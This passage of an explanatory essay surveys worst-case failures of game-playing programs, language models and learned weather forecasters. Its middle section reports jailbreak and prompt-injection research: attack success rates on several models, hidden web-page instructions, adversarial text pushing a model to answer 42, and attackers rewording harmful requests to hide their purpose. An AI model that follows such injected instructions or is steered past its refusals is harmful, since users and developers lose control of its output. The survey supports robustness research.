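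Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested no-limit poker programs with a simple search called local best response. The search can look up how often the program would take each action with each of the 1,326 possible hands. As the program acts, the search updates the probability that it holds each hand. The search then picks the most profitable action, assuming that if the program doesn't fold at once, nobody will bet again.

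This is a crude way to play, but it won heavily:

| Strategy | Game | Loss per hand to the strongest opponent tested, in milli-big-blinds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | No-limit | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | No-limit | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | No-limit | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | No-limit | 3,302 |
| Always fold | No-limit | 750 |
| Cepheus | Limit | 0.986 |

A player who always folds loses the forced bets, which alternate between one big blind and half of one. Against its worst opponent, every program tested lost at least four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. The first four figures are lower bounds, while those for folding and for Cepheus are exact. Limit and no-limit losses are not directly comparable, because a no-limit player can lose far more in a single hand.

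The competition results did not show this. Slumbot came second and Act1 third in 2016, and the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 milli-big-blinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but lost more to the search than Act1 did.

Most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands together. Against all four programs, the search won most of its money using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which such programs almost always account for. Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that distinguished every hand, which had required limiting its strategy to two bet sizes. When the search used only those two sizes, it lost 536 milli-big-blinds per hand, although an exact best response would have won 90. When the search could use 56 sizes, it won 2,403 by exploiting the program's limited set of bet sizes.

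An ordinary opponent could not easily copy this attack, because it depends on knowing the program's probabilities for every hand. The evidence is also old, and later poker programs such as DeepStack recalculate their strategy during each hand instead of relying on a stored solution to a smaller game.

### Closely matched agents with different weaknesses

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, also found that head-to-head results can hide differences in exploitability. Rubin studied the competitive card game Legends of Code and Magic. Its champion program, ByteRL, chooses each action with a neural network and does no search. Rubin built a program that samples the opponent's possible cards, plans a whole turn and estimates the result for each sample.

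Rubin then trained an adversary against each program. The adversaries won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the new program with 16 samples. This is a gap of 28 percentage points, although the two programs were almost equal in direct play, where a version of the new program won 50.5% of games against ByteRL. The comparison isn't perfect, because that version used 64 samples and knew less about the opponent's deck.

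More search did not always make the program safer. With 64 samples, the adversary won 69.3% of games. In both cases, search helped against this attack, but a win rate of 62% still shows a substantial weakness.

Search can also make a good strategy slightly worse. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measured exploitability in small card games after a program recalculated its strategy at every decision. One established method seemed to increase exploitability slightly in two games when it started from the strongest strategies, even with extra computing time. The paper attributes part of the noise in its results to random sampling and errors in the program's estimates of hidden cards.

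### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player never needs to randomize its moves, and a solver can label each move as winning or losing. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with such a solver on endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and several small areas remain. The solver works out each area separately and combines the results.

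The hardest set contains 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. The other two sets come from positions later in the solver's own games and from simplified versions of one puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose a losing move:

| Positions | Number | Errors without search | Errors with 100 visits |
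|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Simplified puzzles | 371 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 visits. The strong network's results improved at first and then got worse, which they take as a sign that some of the correct choices were partly due to chance. In one puzzle, KataGo never settled on the only winning move. In another, it chose a winning move with a small search but a losing one with a larger search.

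A single error can lose a game this close. When KataGo played out the positions from perfect games against the solver, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

Many of the mistakes involve long corridors with similar values, which the network has not learned to rank by importance. As in Nim, the right move depends on an exact comparison of separate parts of the board. These error rates are far above KataGo's rate in normal endgames because the book's puzzles are deliberately difficult. They still do not measure its worst case, since nobody chose the puzzles to defeat it. Husna and Müller describe a similar surprise in Awari, where experts had thought two programs almost perfect until researchers solved the game. The programs had been choosing a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

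No such check exists yet for a complete game of Go on a 7-by-7 board. *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) reported that the professional Li Zhe had found perfect play, but this was based on expert analysis, not a computer proof. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a cut by White that earlier analyses had missed. The cut appears to reduce Black's winning margin under Japanese rules from nine points to eight.

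KataGo's developers found such moves by building an opening book. After each search, they excluded the program's highest-ranked move and searched again, which forced it to examine moves it would normally ignore. They suspect that most main lines in the 7-by-7 book are perfect but say there is no proof. On the 9-by-9 board, an update in February 2026 still corrected blind spots and changed the evaluations of some lines from draws to wins or losses.

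### What a low worst case requires

A strategy is safe against every opponent only if the method that produces it accounts for every reply, including replies that a sensible player would never choose. Cepheus did this by updating its regrets throughout the game. A solver does it by proof, so its answer can be correct even when the neural network guiding it misjudges some moves. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, used a network to decide which moves to try first in proving whether a group lives. In one problem the network favoured a roundabout line, which lengthened the search to about 300,000 simulations, but the solver still found a correct proof.

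Neither method is feasible in larger games, so researchers have to approximate them. They can train a dedicated exploiter alongside the main program, as in one of the algorithms in Ding (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, or change self-play so that it converges instead of cycling.

DeepNash took the second approach in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each round of training adjusts the game's rewards using a reference strategy. Self-play in the adjusted game then settles on a new strategy, which becomes the reference for the next round. The paper reports that repeating these steps leads to an approximate equilibrium. But Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces, far too many to calculate DeepNash's exploitability as researchers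 did for Cepheus.

A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, has had a stronger test. For *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) paid Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, to play it 20 times over three weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

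That result is good evidence that an expert cannot quickly find a weakness in Ataraxos, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic attack. There appears to be no comparable published attack on DeepNash or Ataraxos.

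## Whether scale and reasoning help language models catch their own blind spots

KataGo cannot detect that a position is unusual, but a person who knows the rules of Go can stop, count the liberties of a ring of stones and see the danger.

Like people, language models can put a rule into words and apply it to a new case. A model that reasons in general terms might therefore notice an odd input, check it and recover, even without training on that particular attack. But this works only if something prompts the model to check, and if the check is more reliable than the original judgement.

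### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Much of the evidence comes from jailbreak and prompt injection attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

Prompt injections now rarely work on the best models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic reports that none succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

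An older model, Opus 4.5, had done much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% in 100. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that attacks almost never work in some scenarios but succeed within a few attempts in others.

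Results also depend on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Extended reasoning was not enough protection there, though the model might have done worse without it.

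Even a measured failure rate of zero doesn't rule out failures. By the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and attackers can look for different ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that attacked 12 published defences. Most were originally reported to have near-zero failure rates, but attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time.

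It is also unclear how much of the recent progress comes from better reasoning. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies (2025) reports that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but Davies attributes the large gains to deliberate investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that screen conversations.

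### Larger models are not reliably safer

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One attack used the model's gradients to search for text that would overcome a refusal. The other chose from a set of ready-made ways to disguise a request. The table shows how often each worked within ten attempts, and how many trillion arithmetic operations it needed to reach a 50% success rate:

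| Parameters | Gradient attack: success | Gradient attack: operations | Ready-made attack: success | Ready-made attack: operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running the model for each query, since the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation to run. The ready-made attack still needed little computation and worked almost as often on the largest model, so an attacker can use it instead.

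Much larger models can be just as vulnerable. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against models with 12 billion, 675 billion and a trillion parameters, all in their standard mode. The most resistant of the ten models tested was Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the trillion-parameter model that reasons before it answers.

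Training can affect a model's resistance to attack more than size does, for better or worse. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The ready-made attack worked 50% of the time after the model had learned from example answers and 67% after it had learned from people's preferences between answers. The rate rose to 90% after further training on problems with checkable answers, even though this kind of training usually improves reasoning.

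In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models as classifiers, for example to detect spam, because this makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Their main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) to add to the end of a text.

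On film reviews, this attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to fool. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Average-case performance was a poor guide to these results. The smallest and largest models in the family classified about 98% and 99% of ordinary emails correctly.

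### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computation

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers, attacking 200 more examples in each round. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more computation overall.

The defence carried over to some new attacks. Models trained on texts with tokens added at the end also became more robust to tokens inserted near the end, and larger models benefited most. But no model became reliably robust to tokens at the beginning. KataGo's defences likewise failed against new shapes of ring, although moving a few tokens to the front of an email is a much simpler change than forming a new ring.

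To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the trend has roughly the form

A = k · D^s

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the computation spent on adversarial training, and k and s are constants. On spam, s was below 1 for every size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only about 41%, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their spending.

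Larger models had a higher k, which means that attacking them took more compute for the same amount of defence. If k keeps growing with size, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from models of up to about 12 billion parameters. These classifiers answered in a single pass, so they could not reason about a suspicious input.

### Giving a model longer to reason

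Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and conformity to social pressure accounted for half of the failures. A defence that uses a model's confidence in its answers helps ordinary models, but it failed here because long reasoning had made the models overconfident.

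The clearest test of how reasoning length affects adversarial robustness is an older study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned. Neither model had adversarial training for the tasks.

Some of the tasks were mathematics problems. The instructions told the model to ignore any text between two markers, and the adversary controlled that text. The adversary tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. For a fixed amount of adversarial text, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, probably because a model that barely reasons also fails to follow the adversary's instruction to multiply by 7.

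Longer reasoning also helped the model resist instructions that the researchers had hidden in a web page. The instructions told the model to reply with a certain word, and in most settings the attack's success rate fell to zero. Accuracy on adversarial images generally improved with longer reasoning too.

Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the shortest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the longest. The three settings in between each took about 16, so longer reasoning helped overall but not at every step.

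Reasoning made little difference when an attacker could reword requests for help with misuse. The attacker, another language model with up to 25 attempts, usually succeeded within a few. It often removed the harmful purpose from a request so that answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between their scoring and the model's policies rather than a failure of robustness. Whether or not they are right, more reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule but can't settle what an unclear rule should cover.

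### How written steps can lead to a recovery

Zaremba and colleagues print one chain of thought in which the model recovers. Between the markers, the adversary had placed 22 multiplication problems, each followed by the answer 42 and a claim that the user wanted this answer. The real question came afterwards: what is 66 × 53? The model considered following the pattern and answering 42, but then worked through the problem:

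1. It separated the text between the markers from the text outside them.
2. It applied the instruction to ignore the marked text, which left only the last question.
3. It split the multiplication into 60 × 50 = 3,000, 60 × 3 = 180, 6 × 50 = 300 and 6 × 3 = 18.
4. It added these to get 3,498, the right answer.

The prompt as a whole was unlike anything a user would normally write, but each step was familiar. KataGo's search also adds steps, but it can't switch to another method when its network is wrong.

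*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. If this holds generally, reasoning makes adversarial training more effective but doesn't replace it.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

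Extra reasoning helped OpenAI's models on average, but not in every case. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. An adversary can also make a model reason less than it should. This attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.

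Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning helps smaller open models too. But the effect reversed when attackers could see the chain of thought, probably because a longer chain has more places where something harmful or secret can appear. If each step had a 0.1% chance of containing such material, the chance of it appearing at least once would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

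OpenAI's results may also be too favourable because most of the attackers had limited resources. The language model that attacked o1 stopped after 25 attempts per case, whereas the cyclic adversary that beat KataGo trained on about a million games. In one of OpenAI's stronger tests, the adversary used gradients to optimise the numbers that represent words inside the model. When it controlled enough of these numbers, it often succeeded even at the longest reasoning tested.

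### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

A distractor is irrelevant material that someone adds to a problem without changing the right answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 sets of tests. The table gives the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025:

| Added text | Average of 11 tests | Contest mathematics | Questions that draw on several documents |
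|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Random conversation | 62.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Text made to resemble the question | 48.0 | 83.2 | 33.0 |

Text that resembled the question lowered scores the most overall, but by only 4.5 points in contest mathematics. The effect may be smaller there because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can check whether a detail matters. To answer a question about documents, the model has to decide which text to rely on, and a distractor can look like evidence.

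Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer about inputs with distractors. Confusing inputs probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the longer reasoning may not fully explain the drop. Access to tools such as document search improved results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones, where the models relied on misleading material and carried it into later steps.

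Training with rewards helped somewhat. A small Qwen model averaged 24.6 when the added text resembled the question. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding it for identifying the useful information raised it to 33.4.

Reasoning models have an advantage over ordinary ones. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details to mathematics problems reduced one ordinary model's accuracy from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, while writing about five times as much text per problem.

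Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind, CatAttack, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems until DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model, got them wrong, and succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems. About 20% of these altered problems also misled R1, DeepSeek's more expensive reasoning model.

The researchers then chose three phrases that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They added these phrases to 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase often quoted as "300%".

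That figure overstates the effect of any one phrase, because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three phrases led to a wrong answer. Even if the phrases did nothing, three independent tries with an error rate of 1.5% would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Individually, the phrases multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The remark about cats was the one at 1.0, so it had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's summary says it more than doubles the chance of an error.

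The phrases also made answers longer, and R1's more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases. Still, an error rate of 4.5% is a mild weakness by historical standards. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reported that adding a few empty phrases to questions cut one system's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%.

### A check that repeats the mistake

One of the CatAttack problems shows how careful reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the opening cost in ten months. The problem asks for the store's monthly revenue. Kim needs a profit of $2,500 a month, so the revenue is $4,000. When the problem also included advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a model answered $4,625.

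The wrong answer makes sense if the model treated the advice as part of the problem. If Kim saves 20% of the profit, only 80% goes towards the cost of the store. The profit must then be $2,500 / 0.8 = $3,125, and adding the expenses gives $4,625.

Suppose the model now checks its answer. Revenue of $4,625 minus expenses of $1,500 leaves $3,125. After saving 20%, Kim has $2,500 a month, or $25,000 over ten months. The answer passes because the check uses the same reading of the problem. To find the mistake, the model would have to ask whether the advice belonged in the calculation, and the arithmetic gives it no reason to do so.

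### Errors that a model corrects only for other people

Models readily criticise their own mistakes once someone points them out. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six frontier models could identify a teenager's writing, then gave them the correct answers and asked them to explain their errors. They blamed the text or the test in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, often mentioning stereotypes, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. A fluent explanation after the fact is therefore poor evidence that a model could have caught the error.

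Noticing an error without help is harder. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting the same mistake in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the experimenter begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3". The model ends its reply there. When the wrong answer is in the user's message instead, the model corrects it to 2.

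Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

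The models clearly knew that 1 + 1 is 2, so they lacked a trigger for the check. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In several cases, it brought an ordinary model close to the accuracy of its reasoning version:

| Model | Accuracy after a planted error | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
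| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the usual training datasets, the median answer contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. Training an ordinary model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared in mathematics even though almost none of the examples were mathematical, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking.

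Tsui also changed the activations inside two small models. These activations differ depending on whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting them towards the user-message values made the models correct more of their own errors. This is stronger causal evidence than Wang and colleagues had for KataGo, where they found channels that respond to rings but did not alter those channels. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the language models' activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for improving self-correction do not explain why an error becomes harder for a model to detect once the model has written it.

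### What a second look can and cannot fix

Planted errors make self-correction look easier than it is, because the model may know enough never to make them itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as part of a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them, which a prompt to check again can't supply.

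*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar limit, finding that models flag more errors in their own claims when those claims appear to come from someone else. The gain is largest in ordinary chat models, and models that already check themselves well improve little. Presenting a claim this way also requires someone to find the faulty step first, which is often the hardest part. Each setting had only 30 cases, too few for detailed comparisons.

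A practical version is to have the model review its work in a new session, where the text looks like someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for this, partly because models that review their work in the same session sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. A new session could help with an error like 1 + 1 = 3, which the model detects when it comes from a user. It helps less with a misreading like the one in the store problem, because the model may misread it the same way again.

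## Weather models that forecast better on average and miss record extremes

Most of the failures described so far appeared when someone searched for them. Weather models can fail without an opponent because some weather is very rare. The past weather a model learns from includes few of the strongest storms and no heatwave hotter than the current record.

### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. A learned model uses a neural network instead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied FourCastNet, an early learned model that describes the atmosphere with 20 variables, such as wind and temperature, on a global grid. If x(t) is the state at time t and θ stands for the network's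 weights, each step is

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

To forecast ten days ahead, the model applies this step 40 times, using each output as the next input.

The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model and goes back to before 1979. Training adjusts the forecasting model's parameters, θ, so that the predicted states come closer to the ones that followed.

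### Average accuracy and the 2026 hurricane season

Learned models now outperform physics-based models on most standard measures. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

The lead extends to hurricanes. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its cyclone model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to September 6, by as much as 30% at five days. The model only matched the official forecasts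 on storm strength.

In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Individual models can still "wildly flip" from one run to the next, a Hurricane Center official says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), so human specialists decide which ones to trust.

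These results show that learned models can forecast dangerous weather well. But DeepMind trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 storms, so the training data already included major hurricanes.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned models on weather that broke local records. The records were the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month at each grid point on land outside Antarctica. In 2020, 162,751 cases broke a heat record, 32,991 a cold record and 53,345 a wind record. One heatwave can produce many cases because it covers many grid points and can last for days.

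Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme values in the training data.

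The way the three models were trained also explains part of this pattern. Each gives a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that highs of 36°C and 42°C are equally likely and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, so even a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would not forecast a record. The other two models were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median outcome and so also discourages extreme forecasts. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may break the record.

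Selecting days because they turned out extreme adds to the effect. Suppose, in a simple model with normal distributions, that the predictable part of the temperature accounts for 80% of its variance. Days that turn out 10 degrees above normal then have an average forecast of 8 degrees above normal, and days that turn out 15 degrees above have an average forecast of 12. The shortfall grows from 2 to 3 degrees even though no better forecast of the average is possible. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues make the same objection to treating growing errors as proof of a cap in *Beyond the record* (2026).

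Zhang and colleagues anticipated the selection problem, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better. However, that comparison covers far fewer cases and still compares a forecast of the average with a single simulation.

### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

An ensemble avoids the mismatch by producing many possible forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two Google DeepMind ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. They counted how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble:

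| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| Operational GenCast | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. Statistical correction, which adjusts forecasts using past errors, closes the gap in the table, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, while the learned ensembles predicted about the right number. In forecasts three days ahead, the learned ensembles' probabilities for record heat scored 21% and 24% better than those of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble on a standard measure that penalises both missed records and false alarms.

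The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the European Centre's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles lost some of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when judged against ERA5. They came out ahead again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are better evidence because neither model had trained directly on them.

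Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on records broken by increasingly large margins. As the margin increased, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew for heat but shrank for wind.

Messori and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models still forecast record extremes better, but their formal review excluded preprints. The two ensemble studies are strong evidence against applying that conclusion to heat forecasts from newer models. However, the studies don't show that those models can extrapolate to weather unlike anything in their training data. London's heat in July 2022 broke the local record but would have been ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model trains on data from both cities.

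### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation more cleanly by controlling the model's training data. They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. It also removed a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on a set of the same size that kept all the strong storms.

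They then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. The copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The copies trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the model wrongly predicted that the storm would weaken.

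The usual scores didn't reveal the problem, because all the copies did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the copies trained without strong storms missed the rapid intensification, so the agreement among those forecasts was falsely reassuring.

The reduced training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones.

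Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast many storms in that region reaching pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 test storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as a model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because the event resembled earlier extremes elsewhere.

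Sparse training data can therefore cause a blind spot even without self-play or an opponent, much as the rarity of large loops probably causes one in Go. The blind spot depends on whether the data contain events that work in the same way as the extreme being forecast, wherever they happened. But FourCastNet is an old model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme.

Newer models still have trouble predicting storm strength, even when their training includes strong storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But it tended to underestimate their strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. The European Centre's learned model had a similar weakness. WPLG Local 10 reported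 that a correction introduced in August 2026 cut that model's intensity errors to a third in tests on the 2025 season.

### Why physical equations have no ceiling at the record

A physics-based model's equations apply to a record storm just as they do to a weak one. Above the lowest layer of air, for example, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, so the left-hand side measures how steeply pressure changes with distance. Suppose the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre and about 20° latitude. If the left-hand side doubles, the equation gives a wind of about 71 metres per second, even if no storm on record has had wind that fast.

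Even when FourCastNet had trained on all the strong storms, it did not reproduce this balance near their centres. It could forecast those storms fairly well without learning the physical rule. The copies trained without strong storms violated the balance to a similar degree, so Sun and colleagues attribute those copies' failure mainly to the missing examples.

Physical equations don't guarantee a good forecast, because physics-based models have limited resolution and approximate processes such as storm cloud formation. The physics-based ensemble in Wessel and colleagues' study missed many heat records.

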